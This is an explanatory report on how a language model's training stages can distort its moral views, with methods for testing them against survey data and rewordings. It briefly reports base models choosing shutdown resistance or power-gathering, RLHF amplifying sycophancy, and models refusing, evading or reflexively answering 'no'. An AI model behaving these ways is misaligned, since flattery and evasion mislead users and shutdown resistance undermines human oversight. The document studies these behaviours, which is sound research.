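# Tracing a language model's moral disagreements with people to their causes in training

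## How a language model comes to hold moral views, and what can distort them

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask moral questions of chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the answers sometimes differ from those most people would give. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how several models and a representative sample of 285 people in the United States responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices or to allow medically assisted suicide. The models advised against acting more often than the people did, even when acting might have helped more people.

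Such cautious advice may come from a principle about not causing harm that the model picked up and applies consistently, or the people who rated its answers during training may simply have liked cautious ones. The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good (saving water in a drought, for example), and there the models were more altruistic than the people. Approving of this altruism doesn't show that it came from moral reasoning. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports the researchers' warning that it, too, may come from training for helpfulness instead.

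Saying that a model "holds a view" is shorthand for a description of its answers, and does not assume that the model believes anything. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability, across many questions on that topic, that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral.

### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a typical sequence of pretraining on text, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning. Any of these stages can distort the model's moral views.

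In pretraining, the developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that the main pretraining text for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, comes to 22.4 terabytes.

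Base models learn moral distinctions even though nobody sets out to teach them ethics. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven families of models for the five foundations of a well-known psychological theory of morality, among them care, fairness and loyalty. Each foundation already had its own direction in the internal activity of the base models. Later training strengthened or weakened these directions, differently in each family, but did not create them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) drew moral labels from base models without human supervision, using an algorithm that looks for the most coherent set of labels. Models fine-tuned on these labels did as well as models fine-tuned on human labels, or better. So base models learn ordinary moral opinion from their training text, and presumably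 its imbalances too.

Slanted text is therefore the earliest possible source of distortion, including political slant, a systematic lean in the model's answers towards one political side. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the cleanest experiment on this, though only with writing about AI. They pretrained models from scratch and varied only that writing. With ordinary web text, the base model picked the misaligned option (resisting shutdown, say, or gathering power) in 45% of their test questions. When about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behave well, the rate was 9%. The team had written those documents around the test questions, which alone would make the result suspect, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on other questions with no matching documents. Giving the models the same later training narrowed the gap but didn't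 close it. The experiment doesn't show whether a slant on abortion or taxation would last as well.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect questions with example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. OLMo 2's set has 939,000 examples. Skewed example answers may distort the model's views at this stage. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small base model on two popular datasets, neither of which was designed to teach views on immigration. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Bhatia and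 colleagues suspect that WildChat's effect comes from GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse or hedge, which the fine-tuned model would then have learned as a stance on immigration.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's moral views. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers trained models on material meant to instil compassion, including compassion for animals, and then fine-tuned them on either general helpfulness examples or programming examples. The helpfulness examples damaged the models' moral reasoning, but the programming examples did not.

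In the next stage, annotators, who may be people or other models, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A narrow group of annotators can unintentionally pass on its own moral views, and a broad group is hard to assemble. Bhatia and colleagues point out that PRISM, a collection of prompts from people in 75 countries, still comes mostly from fluent English speakers in the United States, Britain and Europe. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may also err in the same direction. The usual quality check looks for disagreement between annotators, so it would miss such errors. The paper does not measure how much this has distorted the data.

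From the comparisons the developers often train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of about 0.4 gives 60%. The reward model then scores answers that no annotator saw, and quirks appear in these scores, some of which have nothing to do with the annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama favour different values from those built on Google's Gemma, even when both are trained on the same comparisons.

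Preference optimization trains the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal by training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The suspected distortion at this stage is sycophancy, in which the model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to think or want to hear. *Rater State Bias* cites evidence that, in existing comparison data, answers that match the user's views are more likely to win.

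Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a small leaning among annotators into a large one in the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model agrees with the user's moral opinion in half of its answers, and that annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which gives it a reward about 0.4 higher. At the optimum, training multiplies the relative probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. With β = 0.2, the odds of agreement rise from 1 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1, so the model agrees in 88% of its answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, roughly, agreement grows when, among the answers the starting model already gives, those that endorse the user tend to earn more reward.

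Annotators can pass on a moral preference only if the two answers they compare differ morally. Bhatia and colleagues found that the paired answers in two standard comparison datasets mostly differ in style and tone instead. Preference optimization moved the models' stances little, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. When they wrote pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO moved the stances a great deal.

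Many developers add a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. No program can check answers to moral questions, so training moral judgment this way requires a judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind had a small model judge itself. It wrote several competing arguments about each of a set of dilemmas from classic novels, each time arguing from one assigned ethical theory, then compared the arguments in pairs and received reward for the winners. The reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style that the team tracked. After training, the model gave far fewer hedged answers and changed its verdict half as often when the options appeared in reverse order. But it sided with the user about as often as before, and its accuracy at picking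 the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

### Artifacts and principles

A moral departure is a moral verdict on which a model reliably differs from a stated group of people. A verdict that changes with the phrasing of the question is not reliable, and the group must be stated because a model may differ from one population while agreeing with another. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), for instance, compared models with respondents to a nationally representative survey and found that models differ more from the respondents, and from one another, as they become more capable.

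A training artifact is a cause in training that would have led the model to its moral verdict whether or not good moral reasons supported it. Principled generalization means consistently applying a principle learned in some cases to new ones, even where the model's teachers judge otherwise. Suppose a model learns that suffering counts, whoever suffers, from examples that are all about people and dogs. If it then objects to fish farming, its view is a moral departure from that of its fish-eating teachers, and the departure may be principled.

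It is fairly clear that models can apply a learned principle to new cases. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models on reasoning in the style of particular ethical theories and tested them on unfamiliar dilemmas. The models' agreement with the assigned theory rose on the new cases, more for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, than for deontology, which judges them by duties. Unlike the researchers in this study, an investigator who starts from a finished chatbot doesn't know which principle was trained in.

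Showing that the verdict came from training doesn't help either, because everything a model does comes from training, including the objection to fish farming.

The model's own explanation is poor evidence too. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 600 answers from 13 models by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages, compared with perhaps 20% of human answers, and small models scored nearly as high as large ones. Some models gave high-stage reasons but made choices that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues attribute this pattern to alignment training, which follows pretraining. Their evidence for that explanation is thin, because the type of training had no significant effect of its own and they tested no plain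 base model, but the mismatch between reasons and choices does not depend on it.

Other work suggests how the mismatch could arise. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recovered a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed that activity towards a wrong answer, the model often changed its answer and sometimes made up facts in its written reasoning to support it. Whether the reasons come before or after the decision also seems to matter. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that reasons written before a moral decision match it better than reasons written afterwards, though this is only a correlation.

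This doesn't show that a model's stated reasons never influence its moral judgments. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work in which irrelevant emotional detail shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, but also work in which judges rated models' moral reasoning as equal to or better than people's under favourable conditions.

A useful test of whether a cause has distorted a model's moral view is whether the cause would have produced the same verdict regardless of the reasons for it. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation for the same patient. The patient's condition can't explain that difference, but a reward for cautious-sounding answers would, whatever the medical facts. The fish-farming model's objection, by contrast, should weaken if the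 model is convinced that fish cannot suffer.

Real cases will often be mixed. Annotators may have favoured caution partly because caution was right in the cases they saw. A training artifact can also produce a correct verdict by luck, so whether a cause discredits a view is a separate question.

### The order of the tests

The diagnosis runs from cheap tests to expensive ones, and each step needs a particular kind of access.

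1. Measure the disagreement with a named group of people. This needs the model's answers and survey answers from the group.
2. Reword the question, and vary the opinion that the user voices. This needs answers only.
3. Put the same questions to checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different points in training. This needs the checkpoints.
4. Score opposing answers with the reward model. This needs the reward model.
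5. Compare the verdict with the annotators' own views, and check for a political slant. The comparison needs records of who the annotators were; the check for slant can start from answers alone.
6. Estimate how much each training example contributed to the verdict, which researchers call training-data attribution. This needs the training data and the model's weights.
7. Remove or change the suspect examples, retrain, and see whether the verdict goes away. This procedure, an ablation, needs the data, the training code and a good deal of computing power.

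If an early check shows that the model's verdict flips with the wording, the model has no stable view on the subject to trace. It may still have a habit, such as a tendency to answer "no", and the later steps should then trace the cause of that habit.

Outsiders can study only the answers of most commercial chatbots, but they can examine open models in much more detail. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists freely downloadable checkpoints from successive training stages for several sizes of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 and for the Tülu and Zephyr models. OLMo 2's full training data is also available. These families were trained with DPO, so there may be no separate reward model to examine in the fourth step. An investigator can instead work out an implied reward model, because under DPO an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after DPO to its probability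 before, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that question.

Retraining takes the most compute. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their pretraining runs, for models of modest size, took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. They also found that changing only the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. If the checkpoints show that a view first appeared in fine-tuning, an investigator can restart from the saved base model without repeating pretraining.

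## Measuring whether a model disagrees with people, and with which people

Polling organisations have put thousands of moral and political questions to large samples of people and recorded who gave which answer. An investigator can put the same questions to a model and compare its answers with theirs. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that became standard. Its dataset, OpinionQA, holds 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center, on topics from abortion to automation. Pew also records each respondent's age, income, religion and politics, so the team could calculate how the US public as a whole answered, and how each of 60 groups within it did.

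A model's answer to such a question is a set of probabilities. The team showed the model the question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next word. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, so that they could be compared with the shares of people who chose each option. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, but an investigator can ask them the same question many times and count the answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) lists another method, in which the model states the percentages itself.

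### The alignment score

Most survey answers have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much", "not at all". If everyone in a group answered "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always answers "not at all". Measures that ignore the order would rate the two models as equally far off. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, counting how much probability moves and how many steps it moves. With N options, the score is:

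score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The distance is largest, at N − 1, when all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. The score ranges from 0 for opposite ends to 1 for identical distributions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a shortcut for ordered options, adding up the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a survey question reads "How wrong is it to buy farmed fish?"

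| Answer | People | Model | Running total, people | Running total, model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all wrong | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Not too wrong | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Somewhat wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Very wrong | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.3, so the score is 1 − 1.3/3, or about 0.57. An investigator averages the scores over all the questions.

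A score like 0.57 needs careful interpretation. A model with no view, which gave each option a probability of 0.25, would score 0.83 against these people, while a model that always gave their most common answer, "not at all wrong", would score only 0.67. So a high score doesn't show that a model agrees with people, and a low one may mean only that the model always gives the same answer where people are divided. The score should be reported with the score for equal probabilities and with whether the model's most probable option is also the group's most common answer.

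### Which groups the models resembled

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all of them now old. Four were base models, and five had further training on human-written examples or human feedback. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's further-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated, high-income people, who often had no religion. AI21 Labs' further-trained model stayed close to the base models' pattern, so such training does not always produce this shift.

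The scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and its feedback-trained text-davinci-003 show how large the shift was:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The closest group changed, but text-davinci-003 also scored lower than davinci against every group, and each drop is larger than any difference between groups in the davinci column. Santurkar and colleagues traced much of this decline to text-davinci-003 typically putting more than 99% of its probability on one option. When they sharpened the human data in the same way, so that each group gave only its most common answer, the model matched liberals and moderates well. It had reproduced these groups' majority opinions but not the minority opinions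 within them. The comparison is also not a clean before-and-after test, because text-davinci-003 descends from a different base model.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, raised a more basic objection. They put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that the models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. After averaging over different orders of the options, they found that base models spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. Such a model will look most like the groups of people whose answers are most evenly spread. In the Pew surveys, these are people on low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the groups that base models had seemed to resemble. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found poorly represented, gave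 the least evenly spread answers in their categories.

If this is right, base models resemble poorer moderates because those people's answers are spread more evenly across the options. The objection is strong for base models but weaker for models with further training, whose answers varied more from question to question. Even there, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the liberal shift is partly an artifact of option order. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and report that their results held, which is hard to reconcile with the later findings. Anyone who claims that a model resembles some group should at least show that the model's answers are closer to the group's than evenly spread answers would be.

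*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with the assistants made from them. Each model played a survey participant and answered 59 Pew questions about the economy in its own words, and a second model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In every comparison, the base model's answers were closer to people's answers than the assistant's were. For the largest pair, from the Olmo 3 family, the average distance from the human answers was 0.44 for the base model and 0.64 for the assistant, while an even spread over the options would have given 0.58. The assistants also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, whereas the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

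The team then asked the models what percentage of people would choose each option. The Olmo 3 assistant did better than its base model, with a distance of 0.35 against 0.46. So a model can predict public opinion fairly well and still give different answers when it speaks as a member of the public. This question can also help trace the cause of a moral disagreement. If the model correctly predicts that most people see nothing wrong with farmed fish but still calls it very wrong, ignorance of public opinion is not the cause.

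Newer models don't obviously match people's answers better than older ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six recent models play 640 invented citizens and answer eight policy questions. The share choosing a given option differed from the share in the real population by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. The difference was 31 points for GPT-6-sol and 30 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. These are tests of imitation, and a model's own default verdict may differ from the answer it gives when playing someone else.

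### Comparing across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries with 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options and so also suits questions with unordered options.

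The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring the answers closer to Russian opinion. Surprisingly, given the earlier results for OpenAI's models, the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

However, a model can be closer to one country's opinions than to others' and still be far from them. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 83.08% of Russians, 48.67% of Turks and 41.2% of Americans chose it, so even the Americans were almost 40 points away from the model. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of both Americans and Russians answered "morally unacceptable",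 and the model gave that answer 0.8% of the time. Two thirds of its answers were "depends on the situation". That may be a considered position or a trained habit of not taking sides, and the score can't distinguish the two.

### Choosing the people to compare with

The right people to compare with depend on what the investigator wants to find out.

Comparing the model with a national sample shows whether it disagrees with the public that uses it. To learn what training did, it is better to compare the model with its annotators, since a model that differs from the public but agrees with its annotators has probably learned what they taught it. However, annotators' moral views are rarely recorded. Durmus and colleagues could say only that most of the human feedback for their model came from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Experts are a sensible baseline where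 a verdict depends on specialist facts, such as how likely a treatment is to harm a patient. But they disagree among themselves on the moral part of the question, so they provide a range of answers rather than a correct one.

The developer's written rules are a different kind of baseline. They provide no distribution of answers to measure a distance from, so someone has to read them and judge whether the model's verdict complies. Some of the written principles behind Anthropic's model draw on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A model trained on such principles might reject the World Values Survey statement that employers should prefer citizens to immigrants when jobs are scarce. It would then be following its rules but disagreeing with every respondent who agreed with the statement.

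Survey baselines also go out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, stress that people's values shift with their circumstances, and that security or scarcity in their early years shapes which values they prioritize. The Pew answers that Grief-Albert and colleagues used date from 2019, while their models learned from text up to 2024 or 2025, so some of the gap may come from changes in people's values since the survey.

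Even a well-chosen average can mislead, because it may describe hardly anyone. Suppose that 15% of the people in the fish survey are vegetarians, and that their answers split as the model's did, with 60% saying "very wrong". The other 85% would have to split roughly 0.45, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.01 to produce the public's overall figures. The model still scores 0.57 against the public, but it scores 1 against the vegetarians. The vegetarians also score 0.57 against the public, so the model is no further from the average than a sizeable group of ordinary people.

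An investigator should therefore treat a departure as peculiar to the model only if it exceeds the spread among human groups. To check this, the investigator scores every group against the whole public on the same questions and sees where the model falls. If the lowest-scoring group were at 0.80, a model at 0.57 would be outside the human range. Small groups make this range unreliable. *Cultural Misalignment* notes that 15 respondents give a much less stable picture than 350, so it redraws the human answers at random 1,000 times and records how much the distance changes. When an investigator searches 60 groups for a match, one will probably be close to the model by chance, so a match found on some questions should also hold on others.

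By this standard the models in OpinionQA did stand out, because all 60 groups were closer to the overall public than any model was. This is partly because the public's answers include each group's, and partly because the models tend to give a single answer. Santurkar and colleagues also found that most models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

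The group a model resembled most overall was its closest match on only 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. Even text-davinci-003, which was generally liberal, was closest to conservatives on religion. If a model agrees with a different group on each topic, averaging over topics can make it look unlike any human group. A comparison meant to trace a particular verdict should therefore cover only questions on that subject.

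A model's moral judgment may be an artifact of training even if it falls within the range of human opinion. In that case, researchers need to explain why the model agrees with some people and not others.

### Gaps that grow with capability

Models' moral disagreements with people seem to grow as models improve, which suggests that they are more than noise. The clearest evidence comes from Kirgis, who found a widening gap between models and a national sample of Americans. He had 21 models rate 116 short scenes in which someone breaks a moral norm, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with human ratings from a study published in 2015.

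Models and people ranked the scenes roughly similarly, but the models were more lenient about disloyalty, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. They were also somewhat more lenient about disobedience, and harsher about cruelty, cheating and coercion, such as a man telling his fiancée to switch to his political party. Kirgis plotted each model and the average person on the two main dimensions along which the ratings varied. For almost every developer, the larger and newer models lay further from the average person, with less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. The models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer.

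The evidence has limits, most of which Kirgis acknowledges. It rests on one human sample, and the study can't show at which stage of training the differences arose. His guess about loyalty, which nobody has tested, is that it often conflicts with honesty, and developers train directly for honesty. If so, the leniency towards the joking employee could be a principled generalization: a model trained to value frankness may judge it less harshly when it embarrasses an employer. It could equally be that training rewarded honest-sounding answers so heavily that the model gives loyalty less weight regardless of the merits of the case.

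A second line of work tests whether newer versions of ChatGPT have become more utilitarian. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They put two dilemmas to each model 1,000 times. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini did so 99.2% of the time. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. GPT-4o never recommended pushing him, and o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time.

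The researchers wondered whether logically stronger models tend toward utilitarianism because adding up lives is easier to carry out than respecting a person's rights. But they had used only one wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and four wordings, and the trolley result did not hold up. The wording "Should I pull the lever?" had led GPT-4o to refuse or answer evasively, which explained its low figure. When the question described the scene in full, or asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, GPT-4o approved 99% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length, approved every time even with the original wording.

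The footbridge result partly held up. With the scene described in full, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 recommended pushing 71% and 43% of the time, and the other two never did. But when asked whether pushing is permissible, GPT-4o-mini approved in 92% of its answers, more than either reasoning model. Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's approval of pulling the lever fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, though the model version and the wording stayed the same. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. Such a change could also make approval rise or fall between two model versions.

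Reasoning seems to change models' verdicts little. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 scenarios to five recent models with reasoning switched on and off. The verdict changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the models did not consistently shift towards utilitarianism. The test isn't a strong one, because some models barely reasoned (one used an average of 33 tokens, or word pieces, per answer). None of Madur, Himmelreich, or Pfeffer and colleagues put their questions to a human sample, so their results show how models differ from each other, not from people.

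If the gap does grow with capability, one explanation is that more capable models have more insight. They may notice more of what matters in a case, or apply a principle to cases where people make exceptions out of habit. Pfeffer and colleagues cite the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that people's utilitarian judgments come from cooler, more deliberate thinking. On that theory, the models' shift would look like an extension of human reflection. Philosophers dispute whether such thinking deserves more trust, and Himmelreich notes research linking utilitarian-seeming answers in people to self-centred or antisocial attitudes.

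The other explanation is that capability never changes alone. A developer's newer model usually differs from the last one in its training text, its annotators, its reward model and its rules about what to refuse, and any of these could push its verdicts away from the public's. A larger model may also learn a bias in its training data more thoroughly. Newer models are also more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that an early model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, gave many middling probabilities in its moral judgments, while larger and more recent models such as GPT-5.1 gave mostly extreme ones. In the fish example, a model that began with exactly the public's distribution and became certain of the public's favourite answer would fall from a score of 1 to 0.67, even though its top answer stayed the same.

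Both explanations predict the same rising curve, so the curve is not evidence for one over the other. A comparison that varies one thing at a time would be more informative, such as one between models of several sizes trained on the same data by the same procedure. If the gap grew with size among these models, changes in the developer's data and rules could not be the reason, but a bias in the shared data still could be.

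## Testing whether the answer depends on the wording or on the user's opinion

A model that calls fish farming "very wrong" in a survey may call it acceptable when the question is worded differently or when the user mentions owning a fish farm. A verdict counts as a moral departure only if it stays the same under such changes. To check this, the investigator can run a wording test, which varies the phrasing of the moral question, and an opinion-swap test, which varies what the user seems to think about it.

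### The same question in different words

The investigator writes several versions of a question that a consistent person would answer the same way. The versions may reorder or rename the options, ask about refraining instead of acting, or omit the options and let the model answer freely. If a version reverses the meaning of "yes", the investigator converts each answer into the outcome it supports before comparing.

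Models also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In the trolley experiment by Pfeffer and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time. Two of these answers picked at random would contradict each other about 49% of the time. So an investigator who tried two wordings once each and got opposite answers would have learned almost nothing about wording. Detecting an effect of wording requires asking each version many times and comparing the shares of "yes" answers.

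The order of the answer options can strongly affect a model's answer. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports an early experiment that asked GPT-3.5 for its political orientation 1,030 times. The model chose "strongly conservative" 99.6% of the time when the scale ran from liberal to conservative, and "strongly liberal" 99.3% of the time when the scale was reversed. In both cases, it almost always picked the last option. A study that used only one order would have reported an extreme political slant, and the answers would have varied too little to raise doubts.

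A model's habit of favoring one option label can produce what looks like a set of moral preferences. Oh and Demberg (2025) found this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* when they repeated an earlier study by Takemoto. The study used scenarios from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone must decide who dies. Each model chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", and its choices were used to score how strongly it preferred sparing the young over the old, people over pets, and so on. For Llama-2-7B-chat, Oh and Demberg got almost the same scores as Takemoto. When they renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose "(B)" nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

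A model that always picks the same letter should show no preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked how the scenarios were generated. The program had not balanced the order of the two options. For example, the outcome that spared pets was "Case 1" about three quarters of the time, so a leaning towards "Case 1" would look like a preference for pets over people.

The researchers balanced the scenarios and tried 16 versions of the prompt. The versions varied the labels, the order and other details, such as the separators between parts of the prompt and whether it asked which case was better "for you" or for autonomous driving. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same verdict in all 16 versions for only 12.61% of the dilemmas, and the three smaller models in the comparison for 0% to 1.28%. This is a strict test, and the settings allowed some randomness, so part of the variation would probably have appeared without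 any rewording. But the models handled easy cases reliably, such as choosing between killing pedestrians and sparing everyone, so they seem to have understood the task.

Consistency also varies by subject. Oh and Demberg selected dilemmas whose options differed in only one respect and counted how often a model's answers to three versions failed to match. Random guessing would produce a mismatch 75% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's answers failed to match on average 16% of the time when the choice was between people and pets, 22% when it was between more lives and fewer, and 70% when it was between men and women. The model had something like a view on species and numbers but none on sex. Even its better-supported views were fragile, because swapping the labels of the two options produced mismatches in more than half of these cases. An investigator should therefore test the particular verdict,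 since a model's overall consistency is weak evidence about any one of its views.

Forcing a model to choose can also produce a verdict it would not otherwise give. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed this with a popular questionnaire that asks people whether they agree with 62 political statements. Models gave substantially different answers when they were not forced to pick an option. Forced answers also varied with how the instruction forced the choice, and answers changed again when the models wrote freely about the same topics.

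Forcing a model to choose can hide how often it avoids the question. When Pfeffer and colleagues let o1-mini answer the footbridge dilemma freely, it declined to respond in 33.1% of its answers and evaded the question in another 7.4%. Its clear answers favoured pushing the man by about two to one, so a forced choice might well have made it seem to endorse pushing, when it is more accurate to say that it often won't answer.

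The later study *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* put each dilemma to each of its 22 models 60 times, using three question forms, two option orders and ten repetitions of each combination, and averaged the results. Averaging cancels the effect of order but can also hide it. A model that always picks the second option will choose each action half the time, just like a model that favors neither. Investigators should look at the result for each order as well as the average.

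### Acting, refraining and saying "no"

Cheung and colleagues used rewording to examine the cautious advice described at the start of this report. In the first of four studies, they compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, such as the rule against harming one person to help others. Respect for such rules would explain the models' reluctance to act only when acting would have broken one.

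Much of the models' apparent altruism also turned out to be a preference for leaving things as they are. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people.

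The second study, with 474 people, tested logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas and found another pattern. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, so rephrasing it reversed the models' advice. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave a call to help a roommate, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. The third study, with 491 people, found the same patterns in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Rephrasing a question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The tendency to answer "no" may not be universal, since GPT-4o was an exception in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

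Cheung and colleagues had only 13 moral dilemmas. Lee and colleagues tested the preference for inaction on 218, each in two versions that reverse what happens if nobody intervenes. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone with a consistent view on whether the deer should die will answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Answering "no" to both means that the deer's fate depends on what the friend was already going to do.

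| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

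Random answers would favour the same outcome both times in 50% of cases, so two of these models were less consistent than chance and GPT-4o-mini was barely more consistent. In each family the larger model was more consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely answered "no" twice, but it often answered "yes" twice, which is just as inconsistent.

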